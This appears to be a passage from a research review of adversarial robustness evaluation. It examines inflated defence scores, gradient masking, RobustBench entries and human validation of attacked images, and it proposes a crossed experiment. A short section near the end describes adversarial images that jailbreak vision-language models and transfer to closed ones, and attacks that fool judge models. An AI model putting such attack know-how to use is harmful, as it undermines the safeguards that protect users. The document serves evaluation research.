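The complete defence combined three such networks and used no adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, which would have placed it third on RobustBench, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, where the best published figure was 42.67%. With light adversarial training, these rose to about 78% and 51%. When they followed the network's gradients to change a picture towards another class, the changes looked like parts of that class instead of noise.

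### Reasons to doubt the published scores

The 72% comes from 128 test images, so sampling error alone is nearly eight points in either direction. The test used AutoAttack's version for random defences, which runs only two attacks, both gradient-based. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used all four standard AutoAttack attacks during development but did not check the final scores with a gradient-free attack.

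In the same results, 68.75% of the CIFAR-10 images and 37.32% of the CIFAR-100 images survived the two attacks, lower than the published 72% and 48%. The published figures appear to come from running the finished attacked images through the network again. The network adds fresh noise each time, so some images that had fooled it once no longer did. The leaderboard counts the images that survive the attacks, and by that count the CIFAR-100 defence would have been about five points behind the leader.

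CrossMax itself could mask gradients. When the rule takes a median, each class's score comes from a single voter, and a small change to the picture can change which voter that is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game that makes the attacker's task harder. But a gradient based on one voter at a time is a poor guide to fooling all of them, even if a perturbation that fools them all exists. The researchers tested variants of the rule and concluded that it was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

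The layer experiment has a similar limit. Each voting layer's accuracy fell to zero when the attack targeted that layer. An attack on one layer seldom fooled the others, which shows that attacks transfer poorly between layers, but an attack designed against all the layers together might still succeed.

### The adaptive evaluation and its error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, designed an attack for this defence. They traced the defence's gradient masking to its randomness and its way of combining votes, and initially reported that the attack reduced robust accuracy almost to zero.

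That result depended on a programming error. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each one to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's picture instead of the original. When Fort ran the code, the total change reached 15.8/255 in the second round and about 30.5/255 in the fourth. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, or 63% of the full range. A change that large can turn any picture grey, so a score near zero under it is no evidence against a defence.

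Fort found the error in December 2024. The first author confirmed it by email, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, who also led the study of relabelled digits, apologised publicly two days later. A misclassified picture disproves a claim of robustness only if it is within the allowed distance of the original, so attackers have to check their results as carefully as defenders do. In this case, comparing the attacked pictures with the originals would have revealed the error.

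Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues acknowledged the error and repeated the attack within the proper budget on 100 test images:

| | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the corrected adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The correction raised the measured robustness from almost none to a little. With 100 images, the true value for CIFAR-100 could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, but not near 48%. The CIFAR-10 figure is far below the 44% for the network Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

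Fort also objects that the first evaluation attacked a quick public demonstration of the defence. On a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of the network, his adaptive attack left accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He calls this figure preliminary and gives no sample size, and because he co-authored the defence, his evaluation is weaker evidence than an independent one. Even if the figure is right, it is less than half of the accuracy originally claimed, so the two sides disagree much less about how far accuracy fell than the exchange suggests.

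### Readable perturbations as a sign of robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their defence on what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Their defence is now a counterexample to at least the strong form of the hypothesis, because attacks on it produced meaningful-looking perturbations, yet a better attack still fooled it on most images.

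Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own work gives another reason for doubt. They found that attacks on ordinary networks, including CLIP, also produce recognisable pictures if the attacker builds the change as a sum of coarse and fine layers. The pictures are recognisable partly because the coarse layers add broad patches of light and colour, like those in real photographs, where the usual method adds static. They can't be a sign that an ordinary network is robust, because its robust accuracy at this budget is zero.

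A network is robust only if it has no unreadable adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, and a search that finds a readable one doesn't rule these out. This matters most when a defence masks its gradients, because a simple search then misses the strongest attacks.

The reverse link, from robustness to readable gradients, has much better support, since adversarially trained networks show it consistently. The experiment by Ganz and colleagues also supports the hypothesis that readable gradients lead to robustness, because training for them raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero. But AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the multi-scale ensemble, so testing Ganz and colleagues' networks with an adaptive attack would provide better evidence than producing more readable pictures. Gradient masking is less likely in these networks because they have an ordinary architecture,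 with no random steps or voting.

Fort, by contrast, argues that benchmarks should not count a successful attack as a failure when people agree with the model's answer. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed an audience two pictures that had fooled his stronger model within the 8/255 budget. The model had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with it.

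He is probably right about some pictures, since Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of invalid images in their own test. But he chose the two examples himself, and a short list of classes makes agreement easier. He also reports no comparison with answers for the unaltered pictures, which can be hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. The demonstration therefore can't show how often the model makes mistakes that people would make too.

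### Networks with a simulated visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layers of an image classifier with a block that simulates V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eye sees. The block's filters are fixed in advance to resemble those of V1 neurons, and it adds random noise because real neurons respond slightly differently each time. According to Hoak and colleagues, adding the block to a ResNet made it more robust to white-box attacks and common corruptions without lowering its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

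Hoak and colleagues could not confirm this, because they had to drop the seven networks with this block when AutoAttack failed to run on them. They attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients, and suggest that the earlier results may have overestimated the networks' robustness.

That suspicion is reasonable but untested. AutoAttack could not run on these networks, so the study has no AutoAttack score for them. An adaptive attack would have to average the gradient over many runs to cancel out the noise, and find a usable direction through any part of the block that stops the gradient. If the networks kept their advantage under such an attack, that would be good evidence that copying early vision helps, especially since their advantage would not come from adversarial training, which produced most of the other robust networks.

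### Generative classifiers and purification

Diffusion models can also serve as a defence. In diffusion-based purification, the defender adds random noise to an incoming picture, has a diffusion model remove the noise, and passes the result to a classifier. Defenders hope that the added noise swamps the attacker's perturbation and that the diffusion model restores only what belongs in a natural photograph.

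The linear classifier shows why noise alone is not enough. An attack of 8/255 moved its score by 0.96. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the size of the attack on each pixel, moves the same score by only about 0.14, because most of it cancels out. The noise hides the perturbation, but the perturbation still determines the classifier's answer. The defence therefore depends mainly on the diffusion model, which is itself a neural network that an attacker can target. Adding more noise gives the attacker less control, but it also removes details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

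A generative classifier uses such a model to classify pictures directly, without a separate classifier. For example, it can add noise to a picture and use the diffusion model to remove it several times, assuming a different class each time, such as cat or dog. It then chooses the class that gave the best reconstruction. If such classifiers do draw more human-like boundaries between classes, their robustness would be a useful test of whether classifying more like people helps a model resist attacks.

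Attacking either design properly takes a lot of computation. If purification takes 100 steps and the attacker averages over 20 random runs to find a reliable direction, each PGD step has to work through 2,000 denoising steps, and a full attack takes many PGD steps per image. An evaluator with limited computing power will be tempted to work through only part of the process or average over fewer runs, and either shortcut can make the defence look stronger than it is.

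RobustBench's rules exclude purification and diffusion-based classification because both rely on random noise. Croce and colleagues make an exception for defences with a mathematical guarantee, such as randomised smoothing, because a proof does not depend on the strength of the attack. An excluded defence's published robustness should not be compared with the leaderboard's figures, though exclusion doesn't mean that the defence has failed. The multi-scale ensemble is also random, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 50 points lower under an adaptive attack than under a standard one.

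### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, the highest confirmed robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. One entry had a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but did not withstand an adaptive attack. The "about 75%" in Bunzel's count comes from that entry.

That entry takes the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operator called MeanSparse after training. The operator pulls internal activations that are close to their average value onto the average. The idea fits the feature view, in which attacks work by combining many weak signals, because it should remove those signals and keep the strong ones. But it also removes the gradient wherever it flattens the activations, as rounding does. RobustBench lists the same pattern for CIFAR-100:

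| Network that received MeanSparse | Robust accuracy without it | AutoAttack with it | Adaptive attack with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the adaptive attack removed the whole gain. The remaining differences in the first and last rows are too small to show that the operator does harm.

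Another CIFAR-10 entry adds a block based on differential equations to a network from Rebuffi and colleagues. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, about five points above the original network's. Attacks designed on the original network and transferred to the altered one lowered this to 64.20%. The transferred attacks succeeded where direct attacks had failed, so the block had mostly hidden the weakness rather than removed it.

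Of the 98 defended networks the leaderboard lists for CIFAR-10, only five have a best-known robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. All five change how the network computes its answer, for example by adding an operator or mixing two networks. Networks that differ from ordinary ones only in their training have held up well, though researchers have not designed an adaptive attack for every one.

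The ten highest entries all rely on adversarial training with generated images, directly or through a network they build on. This favours the view that better use of data raises robustness, and defences built on that view have made the largest gains that survived strong attacks. Data may not be the only limit, because the entries also rely on adversarial training and most use very large networks.

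For ImageNet, the top network in the project's list is a Swin-L transformer with 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.62% clean accuracy. The next is 0.12 points behind. The two datasets' scores aren't comparable, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is tested with a smaller attack budget, but on both datasets the leading networks misclassify many attacked pictures that they classify correctly without an attack.

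### Vision-language and language models

Attacks designed on image classifiers can also work on much larger systems. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used their combination of coarse and fine changes to build pictures that misled large vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. They describe these pictures as early versions of jailbreaks, inputs that lead a model to break its own rules. Because pictures built using other networks still worked on these models, keeping a model's weights secret is not a complete defence.

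For such a model, an evaluator can still use a norm to limit the change to the picture, as Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues did in 2025 when they attacked CLIP-based distances. Deciding whether the attack succeeded is much harder, because a written reply, unlike a classifier's label, can be partly right, evasive, or harmful only in some contexts. If another model judges the reply, an attacker may end up fooling that judge instead of the model under test.

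The limit on changes to the input is also a problem for text. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, but a careful paraphrase can keep the meaning even when it changes every word. Counting changed words doesn't measure the change in meaning, and the ℓ2 norm failed in the same way for the goldfinch and the pineapple. An attacker also doesn't need to make the change invisible if no person reads the prompt before the model does.

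Robustness claims for language models are harder to refute than claims about images, because a defender can reject a successful attack as unrealistic or dispute that the reply was harmful. When a defence is tested on a fixed list of prompts, the usefulness of a low attack success rate also depends on which prompts are on the list.

The most precise results so far come from tasks where an attack cannot change the correct answer. In spam detection, for example, an advertisement for fake watches remains spam however many meaningless tokens an attacker inserts, so the 2026 scaling study could measure how much computation robustness required.

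## What a joint research programme would have to measure

A leaderboard can't show how much adversarial training, generated images and network size each contribute to the best scores, or why some attacks still succeed. To find out, researchers would have to vary the suspected causes separately and compare the networks with people as well as with one another.

### Why studies of one factor cannot divide the gap

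Published networks differ in several ways at once. The 17 additional networks that Reznik tested differ in adversarial training method, pretraining, data filtering and augmentation. The four networks behind the controversial pictures were more alike, but one had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three. Reznik also had only one trained copy of each network, so a result could come from the network's design or from chance in a single training run. Reznik therefore makes no causal claims about the differences. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes the joint effect of data quantity, curation and training method on robustness as poorly understood.

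An experiment that changes one factor and holds the rest fixed avoids this problem, but the effect of that factor can depend on the others. Wang and colleagues found that longer training raised robust accuracy with generated images and lowered it without them, so a study could not report a single effect of longer training. Suppose that better labels alone raise robust accuracy from 50% to 54%, better images alone raise it to 56%, and both together raise it to 65%. Better labels then add four points with the original images and nine points with the better ones. An experiment has to test all four combinations to measure this five-point difference.

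*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining reached a robust accuracy of only 0.31%. AKOrN, a network with oscillating units, reached 64.98% without pretraining and became substantially more robust with it. Testing the pretraining only on a ResNet-50 would have missed this benefit. The scores come from the developers' own test with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, so they need to be checked with an independent adaptive attack before anyone relies on them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also covers architecture, pre-training and optimisation strategy together.

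Invalid images also change the robustness score. Suppose network A withstands attacks on 7,000 of 10,000 photographs, and people reject as invalid 300 of the 3,000 attacked images that fool it. Network B withstands attacks on 7,400, and people reject 700 of the 2,600 that fool it. The raw scores are 70% and 74%, a difference of four points. Without the rejected images, they are 72.2% and 79.6%, a difference of more than seven points. A study without human labels would therefore miss almost half the effect of whatever made B more robust.

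### A crossed design

The following design is a proposal made here, not a summary of a published plan. It crosses three factors with three levels each, which gives 27 combinations and one network for each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Label noise | 0%, 5% or 15% of training labels wrong |
| Image quality | Generated images with an FID of 1.82, 6.79 or 14.26 |
| Training objective | Adversarial training alone, with a penalty on large class regions, or with a generative term |

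Every network is a WideResNet with 53 million parameters, trained on 10 million generated CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used this network size and these three image qualities, so the results can be checked against their scaling law. With correct labels and adversarial training alone, the law predicts robust accuracies under PGD of about 62.6% for the best images, 58.5% for the middle ones and 54.6% for the worst. Each level of each factor appears in nine networks, so an estimate of its average effect doesn't depend on a single training run.

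The penalty on class regions could build on the sampling method in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). During training, the procedure would start from random noise, follow the gradient towards a class for a few steps, and penalise the network for assigning that class a high probability. The generative term would train the same network to estimate how probable an image is, as well as which class it shows. A diffusion-based classifier would be a purer test of generative training, but it would change the architecture.

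Both additions take extra computation for each image, so if total computation is fixed, the network can train on fewer images. If an addition raised the computation per image by a quarter, the network could train on only 8 million images. The scaling law predicts that this would lower robust accuracy by about 0.7 points, and the analysis should allow for that drop.

Testing the effect of label noise requires extra runs. Sanyal and colleagues showed that wrong labels do harm when a network fits them, and a network trained on each image only once has little chance to memorise its label. Three more networks, one for each noise level, should therefore be trained for 100 passes through the same 100,000 images. Wang and colleagues still saw robust overfitting with a set of that size. Even the 0% level would have some wrong labels, because the training attack can create them. Bartoldson and colleagues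 show an image of a horse that looks like either a dog or a horse after the usual ten-step training attack.

All 27 networks share an architecture, so most of the attack code can stay the same. However, the added terms might mask the gradients by flattening them around photographs, so each network should face AutoAttack, attacked images transferred from the other 26 networks, and an adaptive attack that someone outside the training team has designed for its objective. A thousand attack steps on each of the 10,000 test images would add only about 7% to the computation needed to train a network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that adversarial training takes as much computation per image as 27 forward runs of the network, and one attack step takes about two.

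Because the architecture is fixed, this grid can't test whether superposition or too few parameters cause vulnerability. Testing that would require a second grid with larger networks. At 316 million parameters, the largest size in the original scaling study, each run would take about six times as much computation.

### What to measure

Robust accuracy should count only failures on images that still show people the original class. A network fails on a photograph x if an attack finds an image x\* within the budget for which

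$$f(x^*) \neq O(x) \quad\text{and}\quad O(x^*) = O(x)$$

where O is the human oracle. Bartoldson and colleagues removed a photograph from their revised benchmark when people rejected its attacked version. A stricter procedure would attack the same photograph again and show people the new image. The network would count as robust on that photograph only if several rounds produced no failure that people still label correctly.

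*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) offers a tested procedure for collecting such judgements online. The procedure screens participants for colour blindness, checks that they understand the task, and includes six attention checks. The paper's definition of an adversarial example also requires that the most common human label stay the same and that the change be hard to notice. To count as hard to notice, altered pictures must have an average rating within 0.2 points of the average for real ones, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

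They use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any difference larger than 0.2. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because a small study may miss a large difference. Likewise, a claim that label noise has no effect on the robustness of the 27 networks needs a stated margin, such as half a point, and enough data to rule out any larger effect.

Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate pictures from six attacks that have no pixel-norm limit, and none met the standard. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six attacks, so it could help with a first screening but not replace people. The participants rated only how modified a picture looked. To study robustness, researchers would have to ask what the picture shows and should allow the answer "nothing recognisable".

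The programme can then use the images that people relabel to measure invariance errors. If an attack on one network changes an image of a frog so that most people call it a deer, any of the other 26 networks that still classifies it as a frog has made such an error. This test needs no further human labels, but it covers only the class changes that attacks on similar networks happen to produce.

Reznik's method for controversial stimuli would have to change, because when networks are paired only with one another, their agreement with people must average 50%. Pairing each of the 27 networks with the same reference network from outside the grid would make their scores comparable. This would take 2,430 pictures, one per network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The search would also need a picture generator for CIFAR-10, because Reznik's was trained on ImageNet.

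The size of class regions is the easiest outcome to distort by accident. Salvatore and colleagues count an image as part of a class's region if the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They note that robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test photographs they classify correctly, so this threshold excludes many real photographs from a robust network's regions. Label noise would make the problem worse, because a network that has learned that 15% of labels are wrong should give no class a probability much above 0.85, and its regions would seem to vanish. A fairer threshold would be each network's median confidence on the photographs it classifies correctly. The random slices of Fort and colleagues would provide a second estimate that does not depend on how far a search travels from noise.

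### What it would cost

By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for computation, which was accurate to within 1% across their runs, one run of the proposed design takes

$$7{,}822 \times 53{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \approx 4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, and 27 runs take about 1.1 × 10²⁰. Their record network alone took more than 10²¹. At the processor speed behind their estimate of 3,000 years, roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a single processor would need about three days for all 27 runs, or nine days at a third of that speed. Generating the training images would take additional computation.

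Collecting human labels is the larger task. The record network failed on 2,629 attacked images, so ten judgements of each would make 26,290. Reznik's participants judged 168 pictures each, so this would take about 157 people. They earned $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or about $4 each. At that rate, payments would total about $630 for one network and $17,000 for 27, before recruitment fees.

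Those figures are probably too low:

- Some participants fail the checks. Reznik kept 60 of 64, but Fazlija and colleagues obtained only 196 usable sets of answers from 322 invitations in their first three experiments. At that rate, 157 usable participants require about 258 invitations.
- Reznik's participants chose between two classes. Choosing among ten classes and "nothing recognisable" would take longer.
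- The networks in this design are smaller than the record network and would fail more often. A robust accuracy of 62.6% leaves 3,740 failures, which would take about 223 people to label.

Labels for the record network's images can't reduce this work, because an attack produces different images for each network. An attack on one network may add deer-like features to a photograph of a frog, while an attack on another may add only meaningless texture to the same photograph.

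Sampling the failures would save more than reuse would. Collecting ten judgements on each of 500 randomly chosen failures per network would take about 30 people, or about 800 for the whole grid. If people rejected 28% of the images, as in the study of the record network, the standard error of that rate would be two percentage points, equivalent to less than one point of robust accuracy. Some of the savings should go towards labelling attacked images that the networks classified correctly, which Bartoldson and colleagues did not label.

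### Results that would count against each view

If mismatched budgets explain much of the shortfall, scores should stay higher after people remove the invalid images. Suppose instead that, for nearly every photograph whose first attacked version people rejected, repeated attacks find another image that fools the network and still shows the original class. The corrected score would then fall back to the original one, and the choice of budget could not explain the failures.

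The feature view predicts that attacks carry patterns that help to classify ordinary images. Researchers could test this by repeating the next-class experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with attacks on the 27 networks, using only images that people still label correctly. If new networks trained on these images learned nothing that helped them classify ordinary ones, as with Nakkiran's attacks, the remaining failures would look more like defects of individual networks.

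Salvatore and colleagues claim that networks cannot become robust unless their class regions become about as low-dimensional as those of people. A network that became much more robust while its regions stayed the same size would contradict this. If the penalty shrank the regions without raising robust accuracy, their claim could still be true, since they call low dimension necessary but not sufficient. But the correlation they found across 18 networks would then probably be a side effect of adversarial training.

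This design keeps the number of images nearly constant, but the scaling law still provides a comparison. It predicts that a network of this size would gain 5.6 points from ten times as many of the best images. The true gain is probably smaller, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that small networks do worse on large sets than the formula predicts. If a change of objective added more than 5.6 points with the same 10 million images, a shortage of data would not be the main limit at this scale.

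To measure the effect of label quality, the programme would have to compare wrong labels with missing images. By the same formula, training on 15% fewer images would lower robust accuracy by about half a point. If making 15% of the labels wrong lowered it by no more than that, even in the runs that repeat each image 100 times, a wrong label would do no more harm than a missing image. This would be strong evidence against the claim that wrong labels are especially harmful under attack, at least when the errors are placed at random.

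### How this compares with published proposals

Bartoldson and colleagues come closest to a joint study, but they collected human labels for only one network. They call for attacks that produce only valid images and also suggest removing invalid images from training. Validity could therefore be a fourth factor in the design, but people can't check 10 million training images, so a network would have to do most of the checking.

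Reznik proposes generative objectives and cites encouraging results from classifiers built on text-to-image models. These classifiers show a human-like preference for shape, nearly match people's accuracy on unusual pictures and make errors similar to people's. But they also differ from ordinary classifiers in architecture and training data. The generative term in the crossed design would test the effect of the objective separately, though on a much smaller scale.

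The penalty on class regions would directly test the argument of Salvatore and colleagues. The Simons Foundation and Schmidt Sciences funded their work, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's research programme funded the scaling study. The research has been similarly divided, with each group measuring some of the outcomes on its own set of networks.

Rando and colleagues think language models have made adversarial problems harder to define and evaluate. They therefore want papers to state whether they study real security or try to advance scientific understanding, and they want the second kind to concentrate on formal, well-defined problems. This is a reason to keep a joint programme narrow, as the crossed design does by keeping CIFAR-10 and the norm ball.

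Two teams could reach different human-validated scores because they recruited different participants. Researchers should therefore publish the ordinary AutoAttack score beside the human-validated one, along with every attacked image and every individual judgement.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that researchers have moved on from toy problems because they are finally tackling real ones. They note that the field could define similar toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length or a bounded change to a sentence. A crossed experiment on text would need such a limit. It would also need models whose weights and training data researchers control, because developers of closed models often update them without notice.
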